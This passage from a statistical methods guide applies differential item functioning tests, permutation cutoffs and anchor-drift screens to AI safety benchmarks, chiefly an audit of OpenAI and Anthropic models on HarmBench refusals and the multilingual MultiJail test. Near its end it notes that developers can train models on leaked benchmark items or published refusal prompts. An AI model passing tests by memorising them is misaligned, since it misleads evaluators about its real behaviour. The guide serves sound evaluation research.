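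For items that can reach the limit, the correction raises the smallest detectable difference. With 21 and 11 models and pass rates near 50%, a single test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.1 logits. A Bonferroni correction over 398 items raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.83 standard errors and the detectable difference to about 3.5 logits, which means one developer's models would have to pass 85% of the time and the other's 15%. To detect 2.1 logits after the correction, a study would need about 40 models in each group.

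### A cutoff from shuffled labels

Bonferroni treats every item as a separate chance of a false flag, but related items tend to produce false flags together. The maximum-statistic method measures how large the most extreme result is likely to be when there is no DIF:

1. Calculate a test statistic for every item, such as the Mantel-Haenszel chi-square.
2. Shuffle the developer labels among the models within each ability band. Each model keeps its whole row of answers, so one shuffle applies to all items.
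3. Recalculate the statistic for every item and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Set the cutoff at the value that 5% of the recorded maximums exceed, and flag the real items above it.

A false flag occurs only if the largest statistic among the items without DIF exceeds the cutoff, and the method holds the chance of that to about 5%. Shuffling keeps each row of answers intact, so it preserves the relationships between items. Suppose the 398 items were 40 sets of near-identical prompts. The Bonferroni cutoff would still be 3.83 standard errors, but the maximum-statistic cutoff would be about 3.2, which would lower the detectable difference from 3.5 to 3.0 logits. The gain is small if the items are only weakly related.

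Psychologists use the same approach to test whether questionnaires work the same way across groups. *Random Permutation Testing Applied to Measurement Invariance Testing with Ordered-Categorical Indicators* (2018) shuffles group labels to build a reference distribution for a test of the whole questionnaire. For single items, the function described in R Documentation's *permuteMeasEq* records the largest modification index in each shuffle. This index estimates how much the statistical model's fit would improve if one parameter could differ between groups.

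The method also needs fewer shuffles than a separate exact test for each item. When $c$ of $R$ shuffles are at least as extreme as the real result, Zheng and Yang calculate the p-value as

$$p=\frac{1+c}{R+1}.$$

With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.001. For an item to be flagged after a Bonferroni correction for 398 items, it would take at least 7,959 shuffles, none of them giving a result as extreme as the real one. The maximum-statistic method needs only enough shuffles to locate the top 5% of the maximums.

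Shuffling models between the groups can't make up for having few models. With six models per group and no bands, an item is perfectly split if every model in one group passes it and every model in the other fails it. Such an item is significant at the 5% level only if the items that exactly six models pass divide the models in at most 23 different ways. With more than 23, over 5% of the shuffles produce a perfect split on at least one item.

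Like the exact test for a single item, shuffling assumes that the models within a band are equally able and unrelated. If a band is so wide that one developer's models are stronger than the others in it, shuffling removes that gap and the cutoff comes out too low. Near copies of one model also make the cutoff too low unless the analyst shuffles whole lineages.

### A cutoff from simulated responses

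The reference data can also come from a fitted IRT model without DIF:

1. Fit the IRT model to all the responses without using the group labels.
2. Use each AI model's fitted ability and each item's fitted parameters to generate a new table of passes and failures.
3. Leave the group labels as they are and repeat the whole analysis on the new table, including the matching.
4. Record the largest statistic, repeat a few thousand times, and set the cutoff as before.

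Stewart and colleagues used this version with 5,000 simulated tables. Its advantage is that the simulated groups differ in ability as much as the real ones do. If wide bands create false DIF, they also create it in the simulated tables, which raises the cutoff.

However, the method depends on the IRT model being correct, as the single-item bootstrap does. The simulated tables leave out any weaknesses that related AI models share, so the cutoff tends to be too low and the method flags too many items in the real data.

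The cutoff for the single-score analysis of HarmBench is a concern because it came from a one-dimensional, two-parameter model that Stewart and colleagues reject as too simple. That model gave the actual held-out responses a typical probability of 63%, compared with 77% for a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and copyright requests. An analyst can repeat the simulation with the better-fitting model while still matching on the single score. Items that stay above the new cutoff differ by more than the extra dimensions can explain.

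The choice of statistic also affects the cutoff. Stewart and colleagues used the size of the log odds ratio without dividing it by its standard error. Chance alone produces very large log odds ratios on items with few failures, so most of the maximums come from those items and determine the cutoff for the rest.

Suppose half of 400 items have pass rates near 50% and half near 88%, again with groups of 21 and 11 models. The standard errors of the log odds ratios are then 0.74 and 1.15 logits, respectively. If the log odds ratios are not divided by their standard errors, the cutoff is about 4.2 logits, and an item with a pass rate near 50% needs true DIF of 4.8 logits for 80% power, compared with 3.5 logits if they are divided.

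An item with an empty cell can have an infinite log odds ratio. The formula Stewart and colleagues give does not adjust for this, so how their software handles such items may have influenced the cutoff. The problem affects their logistic check less, because its ridge penalty shrinks the noisiest estimates most. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square avoids the problem because it accounts for each item's precision and stays finite. An earlier version of the R function, documented by RDocumentation, also used the largest absolute DIF, whereas the modification index in the other version accounts for precision.

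### False flags that arrive together

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate regardless of how the item tests are related. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version covers every kind of dependence, but for 398 items it divides each p-value limit by about 6.6, which would leave few small studies with enough power.

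Even when the average error rate is right, dependence makes the number of false flags unpredictable. Suppose a leftover ability gap gives the 398 test statistics a correlation of 0.2. The average at the 5% level is still 20 false flags, but a data set in which the groups happen to be evenly matched would have about 11. In the most lopsided 5% of data sets there would be around 47 or more, mostly favouring the same developer. A count well above 20 is therefore weak evidence that some items have DIF. The analyst should compare it with the counts from shuffled or simulated data, which the maximum-statistic method already produces. (On HarmBench, the comparison of closed and open models had 41 flags at item-level cutoffs and none at the family-wise cutoff.)

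### Testing categories before items

Testing whole categories first reduces the number of tests from hundreds to a few. HarmBench has seven content categories, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.007 for each. If the errors of the 67 cybercrime items have an average correlation of 0.1, the smallest detectable mean difference is about 0.9 logits, compared with 3.5 for a single item. The analyst can obtain the p-value by repeatedly shuffling labels and recalculating the category's mean DIF. If DIF might go in both directions within a category, the sum of the squared item statistics is better than the mean.

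A significant result for a category doesn't make its items easier to flag. To keep the overall family-wise error rate at 5%, the analyst would have to divide the category's 0.7% threshold among the 67 cybercrime items, which leaves about 0.01% for each. That is slightly stricter than a Bonferroni correction over all 398 items. The analyst can report that the developers differ on cybercrime and list the items with the largest estimates as examples, without claiming DIF for any one of them.

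### When to accept more false flags

The right level of strictness depends on what happens to a flagged item. In the next table, 20 of 398 items have DIF of 2.1 logits, the groups have 21 and 11 models, and pass rates are near 50%. Its figures are averages from the large-sample formula for independent tests.

| Rule | Items with DIF flagged, out of 20 | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% level, no correction | 19 | 76 |
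| 5% level, no correction | 16 | 19 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% | 11 | 2.6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni | 3 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni or the maximum-statistic method suits a public claim that one developer's models respond differently to a particular prompt, because a single false flag would make the claim wrong. If a reviewer only uses the flags to decide which prompts to read, the uncorrected 20% level may be the better choice. Reading 95 prompts takes an afternoon, whereas Bonferroni would miss 17 of the 20 items with DIF. A lenient level also suits choosing anchor items, because wrongly discarding a sound item does less harm than keeping one with DIF.

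Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% or 20% is a reasonable compromise when each flag leads to costly work, such as having native speakers check a translation. Different methods may still flag different items. On one scale of a personality questionnaire, *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) flagged four items with Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, and the same four plus four others with a lasso penalty. The paper advises investigating items flagged by only one method if resources allow.

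Confirming the items flagged by a lenient screen requires new models, because rerunning the same 32 would reproduce whatever quirks caused the false flags. If the analyst chooses ten of these items before testing the new models, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only ten tests, and the significance level for each is 0.005.

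## A complete example: OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the models' HarmBench scores. They first compared IRT models with one ability and with several, then tested for DIF between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The DIF test flagged 13 prompts on which the two developers' models responded differently at the same estimated overall ability. Almost all of these flags disappeared when the researchers matched models on narrower scores. Mixed abilities are one explanation for the disappearance, but there are at least three others.

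### From the leaderboard to the response matrix

The data come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard with five datasets. One covers social discrimination. The other four might measure harmful refusal, but most models pass nearly every item on three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and Anthropic's red-team prompts), which leaves HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues removed six of the 87 listed models because their results were incomplete. The final data cover 81 models and 398 usable items. A response passed only if both grading models gave it the top score.

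HELM uses HarmBench differently from the benchmark's creators. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), which announced the leaderboard, said HarmBench was included to measure how well jailbreaking techniques work. But according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a page about the same results, HELM sends each harmful request directly. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and grades the answers with its own classifier. The audit is therefore about whether models refuse plain requests, and Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusions to HELM's version.

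The main comparison is between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, whose mean pass rates (0.866 and 0.889) are close enough for matching to be feasible. The groups are also similar in age, since 13 OpenAI entries and 7 Anthropic entries date from 2025. However, there are fewer distinct models than these counts suggest, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear twice, with and without extended thinking, and three OpenAI entries are dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

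A second comparison is between 48 closed models and 33 open-weight ones. The open-weight models still fail about half the prompts, so HarmBench can distinguish between them well. It is much less able to distinguish OpenAI's models from Anthropic's, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as saturated.

### Evidence for more than one ability

To count the abilities, Stewart and colleagues hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted each IRT model to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. They did this for five splits, with 20 starting points per split. The three-ability version assigns every item in advance to one of three types: 199 standard items, which make a direct request; 99 contextual items, which come with a longer scenario; and 100 copyright items. The seven-ability version uses HarmBench's own content categories.

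Lower log-loss means better predictions. The held-out figures are from the audit, and the training figures follow from the audit's AIC values. AIC measures fit, with a penalty for each parameter.

| Abilities | Item parameters | Training log-loss | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Difficulty | 0.31 | 0.330 |
| One | Difficulty, discrimination | 0.47 | 0.470 |
| One | Difficulty, discrimination, minimum pass chance | 0.29 | 0.322 |
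| Three | Difficulty | 0.24 | 0.263 |
| Three | Difficulty, discrimination | 0.23 | 0.258 |
| Seven | Difficulty, discrimination | 0.22 | 0.255 |

The three-ability model predicted hidden responses better than the best one-ability model in all five splits. It gave a hidden response a typical probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the one-ability model. The advantage remains when every item has the same discrimination, so it does not depend on letting discrimination vary between items.

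Most of the gain comes from the copyright items. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, using two abilities instead of one lowered the held-out log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome from about 75% to 76%. The estimated correlation between the standard and contextual abilities was 0.785, while copyright correlated at 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. The audit therefore gives strong evidence against combining copyright with the rest, and weaker evidence against combining standard with contextual requests.

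Separate work gives some support for the second distinction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three main factors across eight safety benchmarks and interpreted the factors as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

In the second row of the table, the two-parameter model has a training log-loss of 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the one-parameter model, even though Stewart and colleagues kept the best of the 20 starts. The one-parameter model is a special case of the two-parameter model in which all discriminations are equal, so the two-parameter model's best fit to the training responses can't be worse. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because it would lower the training loss and raise the held-out loss. Either the fitting procedure missed the best solution or its priors ruled that solution out.

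The follow-up without copyright items supports the same conclusion. The two-parameter model with one ability had an average log-loss of 0.293 in that follow-up. If it fit those same items equally well in the full test, the full-test log-loss of 0.470 would require an average of about 1.0 on the 100 copyright items, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every response.

The failed fit could matter a great deal for the DIF analysis. It doesn't weaken the case for several abilities, because Stewart and colleagues compare the three-ability model with the best one-ability model.

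### Flags under one score and three

The researchers tested for DIF with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure in three ability bands and set the cutoffs using 5,000 simulated response matrices without DIF. An item exceeds the item-level cutoff if its log odds ratio is larger than 95% of the simulated values for that item. The stricter family-wise cutoff comes from the maximum-statistic method. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with ridge-logistic regression.

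| Comparison | Matching score | Items | Item-level flags | Family-wise flags | Family-wise flags, logistic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Overall | 398 | 94 | 13 | 17 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Standard | 199 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Contextual | 99 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Copyright | 100 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed and open | Overall | 398 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
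| Closed and open | Standard | 199 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed and open | Contextual | 99 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed and open | Copyright | 100 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With separate scores, the family-wise flags between OpenAI and Anthropic fall from 13 to 1, and from 17 to 2 in the logistic check. The item-level flags fall only by about half, from 94 to 50, and chance alone would produce about 20. So the flags largely disappear under the strict cutoff but not under the lenient one.

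This difference between the cutoffs would be expected if the DIF shrinks without disappearing. An item with a true DIF of 3 standard errors has an 85% chance of exceeding a 5% item-level cutoff and a 20% chance of exceeding a Bonferroni cutoff for 398 items. If narrower matching shrinks the DIF by a third, to 2 standard errors, those chances fall to 52% and 3%.

No item reached the family-wise cutoff in the comparison of closed and open models, whose mean scores differed by 27 percentage points. A difference in ability alone should not produce flags, but the test could also miss a lot of DIF. With 48 and 33 independent models and pass rates near 50%, an item would need DIF of about 2.1 logits to have an 80% chance of reaching a Bonferroni cutoff. Each group also includes models from several developers, whose peculiarities may cancel out.

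### Why the flags fell

Stewart and colleagues consider mixed abilities a plausible explanation. If one developer's models are better at refusing harmful requests and the other's at withholding copyrighted text, the flagged copyright items should mostly favour one developer and the remaining flagged items the other. The audit's tables give the number of flagged items but not which developer each item favours, so they can't confirm this explanation.

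A simpler check would be to drop the copyright items and match the models on their total score on the other 298. If mixing copyright items into the total caused most of the 13 flags, most of the flags on the remaining items should disappear, even though the models are still matched on a single score.

The narrower scores may instead have absorbed real differences between the developers. On this point, Stewart and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Preston Botter, who co-wrote the audit, on eight open problems in treating benchmarks as measurement systems. They interpret their DIF results as conditional on the matching procedure.

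In the analysis with seven content categories, this kind of matching still flagged two cybercrime items above the family-wise cutoff. The logistic check flagged four cybercrime items and one misinformation item. These flags suggest that the developers' models refuse different cybercrime requests, not that either developer's models are weaker on cybercrime as a whole. Even this is uncertain, because each category has its own 5% error rate. If the seven tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance of a false flag in at least one category.

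Zheng and Yang take more precautions against this problem. They adjust for several abilities, which they identify without using the family labels, and they repeatedly fit their statistical model with some items and some owners' models held out. But they had hundreds of models per benchmark, and repeated splitting would be much less precise with 81.

Lower power is a third possibility. A score based on 99 items is less reliable than one based on 398, and narrower scores may separate the developers into different bands, which leaves fewer models to compare. Having fewer items doesn't reduce power by itself, because the largest chance result tends to be smaller among 99 items than among 398, which makes the family-wise cutoff easier to pass.

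Dividing the items at random would help to show whether lower power or mixed abilities explains the drop in flags. The analyst would split the 398 items into random sets of 199, 99 and 100, and match models on their scores within each set. Each set would contain roughly the same mixture of abilities as the whole test, so DIF caused by the mixture should remain. If the number of flags still fell as much as it did in the audit, the content of the three item types could not be the reason.

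### The model behind the simulated data

The failed two-parameter fit suggests a fourth explanation. The overall score may have produced too many flags because it came from a poor statistical model, and the separate scores may have produced fewer because their model fitted well.

Stewart and colleagues write only that they simulated the data from "the fitted IRT model". They most likely used the two-parameter model with one ability, which they call their baseline for the overall score, but they may have used the one- or three-parameter version. The notebook they released with the audit should show which model they used.

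If the simulated data came from the two-parameter model, the family-wise cutoff may be too low. That model's predictions were less definite than those of the others. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, was 0.156, compared with 0.100 for the one-parameter model. For well-calibrated predictions, these scores mean the likelier outcome typically got a chance of 81% and 89%, respectively. Items simulated from the two-parameter model would have fewer one-sided results than the real ones, so chance would produce fewer extreme odds ratios among them.

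Suppose, for example, that the two developers' models pass the real items 88% of the time but the simulated ones only 75%. A family-wise cutoff of 3.83 standard errors in the simulated data would then be only about 2.9 standard errors for the real items. At that cutoff, 398 independent items without DIF would produce an average of 1.6 family-wise flags instead of the intended 0.05. This increase would not account for all 13 flags.

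The matching could be a bigger problem. If the ability estimates also came from the failed fit, models in the same band may not have been equally able, even on the overall score. Repeating the analysis with models matched on their plain total score and data simulated from the one-parameter model would test both parts of this explanation. The one-parameter model is a reasonable substitute. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted it to the same leaderboard data and obtained an AUC of 0.924 on held-out responses, so it at least ranks passes above failures well.

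### Items that nobody in one group failed

The audit's log odds ratio is infinite when all of one developer's models pass an item and some of the other's fail it. Such items should be common. If every model had its developer's average pass rate on every item, at least one developer would have no failures on about 31% of items.

With that many infinite values, the largest statistic in nearly every simulated matrix would be infinite, and so would the family-wise cutoff. But the audit found 13 flags above a finite cutoff, so the software must have changed these values or skipped the items. The audit's description of the method doesn't mention either step.

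The choice can change the statistic considerably. Suppose four of Anthropic's 11 models fail an item, none of OpenAI's 21 do, and all 32 are in one band. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives a difference of 3.3 logits, while adding 0.1 gives 4.8. The cutoff would change as well, so the effect on the number of flags is hard to predict. Skipping such items would exclude some of the most uneven results from the test.

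Empty cells are unlikely to explain the main finding on their own. The ridge penalty in the logistic check keeps every estimate finite, and that check flagged 17 items under the overall score.

### What happens if related models err together

The model list gives a rough idea of how much shared training among each developer's models may have inflated the DIF. Judging by their names, the 11 Anthropic entries fall into four generations (Claude 3, 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5) and the 21 OpenAI entries into seven groups, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

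If models in the same generation had a correlation of 0.2 on an item after matching on ability, the 32 models would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. A test that ignored this correlation would flag about 40 of 398 items at the 5% level even if none had DIF. At a correlation of 0.5, the models would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the test would flag about 69 items. The 50 item-level flags that remain with separate scores are within this range, so correlation between related models could explain all of them. The 94 flags under the overall score are harder to explain this way. The 13 family-wise flags are too, because even a correlation of 0.5 would produce only about three family-wise flags on average.

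The true correlation on HarmBench is unknown, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found substantially more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The models' average errors on each item had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme items, but models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

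HarmBench probably resembles the first case more than the second. Developers train their models on what to refuse, and successive models may inherit much of that training. Developers have less reason to impose a common policy on numerical estimates.

Shuffling whole generations between the developers would account for the similarity of models within a generation, but no single item could then reach significance after a Bonferroni correction. There are only 330 ways to choose which four of the 11 generations carry the Anthropic label, so an item's p-value can't fall below 0.003, about 24 times the Bonferroni limit for 398 items. Tests of a few whole categories could still reach significance.

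### How far the results extend

Stewart and colleagues call their 81 models a convenience sample and say their DIF result describes these models at one point in time. They also note that the grading models' biases carry over into the response matrix, and that they have not yet shown the same pattern on another benchmark. A different pass rule could also change the results, because theirs treats a response one point short of the top score the same as full compliance.

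The audit appeared in October 2026, but the newest models in its pool, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025, so it contains no evidence about models that either developer released in 2026. Refusal behaviour can change a great deal between generations, as it did from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the biology evaluation.

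## Checking anchor items for drift

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether 16 models newer than those in the HarmBench audit refuse more often than 16 of the audited models did. Evaluators often replace items that have become too easy or too widely known between rounds, so the two rounds may share only part of the test. The shared items can serve as anchors.

Each round's IRT fit sets its own zero point, for example at the average ability of that round's models. To put both rounds on one scale, the analyst compares the anchors' difficulties. The shift of anchor $j$ is

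$$D_j=b_{j,2}-b_{j,1},$$

where $b_{j,1}$ and $b_{j,2}$ are its difficulties in the first and second rounds. The mean of these values is the linking shift. Subtracting it from every second-round ability and difficulty puts them on the first round's scale.

Anchor items can link rounds of testing only if they are as hard as they were before. Drift is a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination between rounds, relative to the other items. It is differential item functioning (DIF) with the round or model generation as the group, so the same tests apply.

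### Only relative shifts are visible

If every anchor became 1 logit easier and the new models were no more able than the old ones, the responses would look the same as if the anchors had not changed and the new models were 1 logit more able. Linking would show a 1-logit rise in ability in both cases.

The responses do show how two anchors have moved relative to each other. Wallin and Huang point out that the contrast

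$$(b_{j,2}-b_{\ell,2})-(b_{j,1}-b_{\ell,1})$$

stays the same wherever each round's zero point lies, because a common shift cancels out. If the contrast isn't zero, at least one of the two anchors has drifted, but the contrast can't show which. If it is zero, both may have drifted by the same amount.

Raw scores are no better at separating a change in the models' behaviour from a change in how the items work. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared adjacent generations of open-source chat models on five trust benchmarks. Over 40 comparisons, the average change was 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the changes were declines. The models' behaviour may have changed that much, but some of the difference could also come from the items.

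### A robust screen on eight anchors

Suppose the difficulties of eight anchors have shifted by −1.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 logits. The first anchor has become much easier, and the others have hardly moved. The mean shift is −0.16 with the first anchor and 0.01 without it. If the analyst keeps it, linking adds 0.16 logits to every new model's ability, and the other seven anchors appear to have become harder by about the same amount.

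*Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* describes this side effect in the Winsteps program, which centres its estimates so that the apparent shifts always sum to zero.

A robust screen measures each shift against the median and the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the upper and lower quartiles, because one extreme anchor barely affects either. Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items in Item Response Theory*, give the statistic as

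$$z_j=\frac{D_j-\text{median}(D)}{0.74\times\text{IQR}(D)}.$$

For normally distributed shifts, 0.74 times the IQR is the standard deviation. In the example, the median is 0, the quartiles are −0.15 and 0.10, and 0.74 times the IQR is 0.185. The first anchor therefore scores −1.4/0.185, or about −7.6. None of the others goes beyond 1.1 in either direction. (Programs define quartiles slightly differently, and another common definition gives −8.4.)

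The usual cutoffs are 1.96, the 5% level, and 2.7, which matches a common rule for outliers in box plots. An ordinary z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation, would be only −2.4 for the same anchor, because the anchor itself inflates the standard deviation. With eight anchors, an ordinary z-score cannot exceed 2.5, however far an anchor drifts. The delta plot, an older check described in *Finding Stability Detecting Unstable Item Parameters in IRT Equating* (2022), has a similar weakness. It compares transformed pass rates and flags items more than 1.96 standard deviations from a fitted line.

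Huynh and Meyer tried the robust screen on a mathematics test taken by two groups of about 4,000 students each. They first screened the discriminations, which removed two anchors, and then the difficulties, which removed six more. The resulting linking shift was 1.07, almost the same as the 1.08 from a standard but more complicated method. Simple averaging over all the anchors gave 1.17.

### What 16 models per round can show

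The screen worked in the eight-anchor example because the stable anchors had shifted by no more than 0.2 logits. With few models, chance alone produces much larger shifts. Near a 50% pass rate, an item's difficulty estimated from 16 models has a standard error of $\sqrt{4/16}$, or 0.5 logits. The shift in that estimate between two rounds, each with a different set of 16 models, has a standard error of 0.71 logits.

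An anchor that really became 1.4 logits easier would therefore have a typical robust z of about −2 instead of −7.6, and the 1.96 cutoff would catch it only about half the time. Each round would need roughly 230 models for the stable anchors to vary as little as they do in the example. With only eight anchors, the IQR is also a noisy estimate, so the screen flags more than the nominal 5% of stable anchors.

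Fixed limits in logits do worse. *How much item drift is too much?* cites a recommended limit of 0.5 logits, chosen because it is a tenth of the typical range of item difficulties (about 5 logits). The American Board of Family Medicine uses 0.6 and typically flags 10% to 25% of its anchors. With 16 models per round, a limit of 0.6 would flag about 40% of the anchors that had not drifted.

Using more anchors makes the link more reliable even if the analyst can't identify which ones have drifted. With eight anchors and 16 models per round, the linking shift has a standard error of about 0.25 logits from chance alone, and one anchor that drifts by −1.4 logits adds an error of 0.18. With 40 anchors, the figures are 0.11 and 0.04. However, if all 40 anchors drift by 0.3 logits in the same direction, the error is still 0.3.

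### Ways of choosing anchors

The best anchors are items that work the same way in both rounds, but testing for that already requires a common scale. Every method of choosing anchors avoids this circularity by making an assumption.

| Method | How it chooses anchors | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Content judgment | Someone who knows the items picks those least likely to change | The judge knows what causes drift |
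| Purification | Start with every item, remove the flagged ones and repeat | Drift roughly cancels out across the starting set |
| Lowest DIF statistic | Test each item against all the others and keep those with the least DIF | Drift roughly cancels out across all items |
| Forward selection | Start with one item and add others in order of their preliminary test results | The preliminary tests rank stable items first |
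| No anchors named in advance | Choose the zero point that gives the simplest pattern of shifts | Usually, that most items are stable |

The choice of anchor item can determine the result. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-item exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first item as the anchor, almost every other item appeared to differ in difficulty between the sessions. A data-driven method selected item 12 instead.

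Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015), in *A Framework for Anchor Methods and an Iterative Forward Approach*, compared nine anchor methods in simulations of a 40-item test with 250 to 1,500 people per group. In the conditions with DIF, 15%, 30% or 45% of the items differed in difficulty between the groups by 0.6 logits. When these differences balanced out across the groups, most methods wrongly flagged about 5% or less of the items without DIF. When all of the differences disadvantaged the same group, most methods wrongly flagged too many items, and for most of these methods the error rate rose with sample size. Testing each item against all the others usually did worst. Purification starts with that same test, so its initial results were also biased.

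A version of forward selection did best. It uses each item in turn as the only anchor, tests all the others against it, and ranks the items by how few significant results they produce. It starts with the top-ranked item and keeps adding the next one as long as the anchor set has fewer items than currently appear free of DIF. With more than 1,000 people per group, this method had low false-alarm rates in every condition.

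That ranking would be nearly useless with 16 models per round. The difference between two items' shifts has a standard error of 1 logit. When compared with a stable anchor, an item that drifted by 0.6 logits would therefore show a significant difference only 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an item that didn't drift. Most items would have about the same small number of significant results, so chance would largely determine their order.

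Kopf and colleagues also found that sets of four anchors could make items without DIF look as if they had it, even when none of the anchors had DIF. When many items had DIF in the same direction, the selection methods tended to pick DIF-free items with large chance differences between the groups, and those differences shifted the scale. Longer anchor sets reduced the effect.

Some methods don't require anchors to be chosen in advance. The lasso approach sets the median shift to zero. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) estimates the linking shift while giving outlying items little or no influence, then flags those items. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, shift one group's item difficulties relative to the other's to maximize the Gini index, a measure of inequality, so that a few items account for as much of the total difference as possible.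 For the eight anchors above, this puts the zero point at 0.1, a negligible difference from the median of 0.

Strobl and colleagues recommend plotting the index across all possible zero points, because a second peak may reveal a cluster of items that have moved together. The plot can't show which cluster is stable. They stress that in real data nobody can verify beforehand that most items are free of DIF or that DIF balances out.

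*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that the anchors chosen by stepwise selection depend on the starting set. It also warns that tests run after choosing anchors from the responses may not keep their stated error rates, because they ignore the uncertainty in that choice.

With a few dozen models, the analyst should choose anchors by content and history and use the robust screen only to look for very large drift. Kopf and colleagues note that experts often can't identify DIF-free items in advance, which limits content judgment. But evaluators of AI models have some useful information, such as whether an item has ever been public and whether its grading depends on another model.

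### The MultiJail anchors

Zhang and colleagues had to choose anchors for MultiJail, where the groups were ten languages instead of two rounds. Purification failed because it required a prompt to work the same way in every language, and a prompt could work the same way in English and Italian but differently in Swahili. Among prompts with safe-response rates between 5% and 95%, purification left no anchors. Without that limit, it left anchors that covered only a narrow range of difficulty. The estimates of overall language difficulty and prompt-specific DIF then had a correlation of 0.94, so the analysis could hardly separate them.

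Zhang and colleagues therefore used a version of the lowest-statistic method. They kept the prompts within the 5% to 95% limits and calculated Lord's chi-square between English and each other language. This statistic compares an item's difficulty and discrimination in two groups, allowing for the precision of the estimates. They averaged this statistic over the nine languages and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. A low average does not guarantee that a prompt works the same way in every language, and the logistic-regression and Mantel-Haenszel checks indicated only that the anchors had less DIF than the other candidates.

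They also tested the method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The simulation had the same dimensions as the real study, and it used the one-parameter model and the difficulties estimated from the real data. Between 10% and 50% of the prompts had DIF, in one of three patterns:

- In the balanced pattern, half of these prompts were harder by 0.46 in the other languages and half were easier by 0.46.
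- In the one-directional pattern, all of them were harder by 0.46.
- In the realistic pattern, the sizes came from the MultiJail estimates, with 59% of the prompts harder and 41% easier.

Zhang and colleagues ran each combination 300 times. The table shows anchor contamination, the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Prompts with DIF | Random choice | Balanced | Realistic | One direction |
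|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 17% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 27% | 60% |

When half the prompts had DIF in the same direction, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random. This is probably because the zero point moves towards the affected prompts as their share grows, until the unaffected prompts look like the outliers. With 60% of the anchors harder by 0.46, the average anchor is 0.28 harder, and an analyst who trusted those anchors would overestimate the language's overall difficulty by 0.28.

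The realistic results are less reassuring than they look, because the simulation took the sizes and directions of DIF from estimates that already relied on the chosen anchors. Zhang and colleagues therefore call this pattern a self-consistency check rather than independent validation. The simulation also drew an ability for each of the 61 configurations independently and gave them no lasting quirks on particular prompts. The real configurations came from 16 base models, so choosing anchors from their responses is harder than the table suggests.

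### Causes of drift in AI tests

Changing the grader can shift results on many items at once. GPT-5.2 graded the MultiJail responses, and Zhang and colleagues regraded some of them with two other models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the share of responses graded unsafe rose from 6.6% to 9.7% (0.4 logits) for GPT-4o mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% (0.2 logits) for one Grok configuration. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini's share rose by 1.3 percentage points and DeepSeek's fell by 0.8. An evaluator who switched graders between rounds could mistake such shifts for changes in the models. Checking the anchors would detect the switch only if it affected some of them more than others.

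Changed prompts and tools also cause drift. *The Wording Effect* (2026) distinguishes cases where a model fails the original question but passes the reworded one from cases where the reverse happens. Rewording may therefore make some items harder and others easier, which does relatively little damage to a link. A new tool is more likely to shift difficulty in one direction. A code interpreter, for example, makes calculation items easier and has little effect on most others, much as calculators did in schools.

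Leaked items are the most serious cause of drift. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can enter the training data of later models. Similarly, a developer can train its models to refuse the published prompts of a refusal test. Human testing has the same problem when too many students have seen a question. He (2019) warns that shared items may distort a link because of overexposure or curriculum changes, and advises dealing with such items before linking the scales.

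A model that has memorised an item passes it whatever its ability. If a share $m$ of the new models have memorised an item, and the others pass it with probability $P$, the overall pass rate is

$$m+(1-m)P.$$

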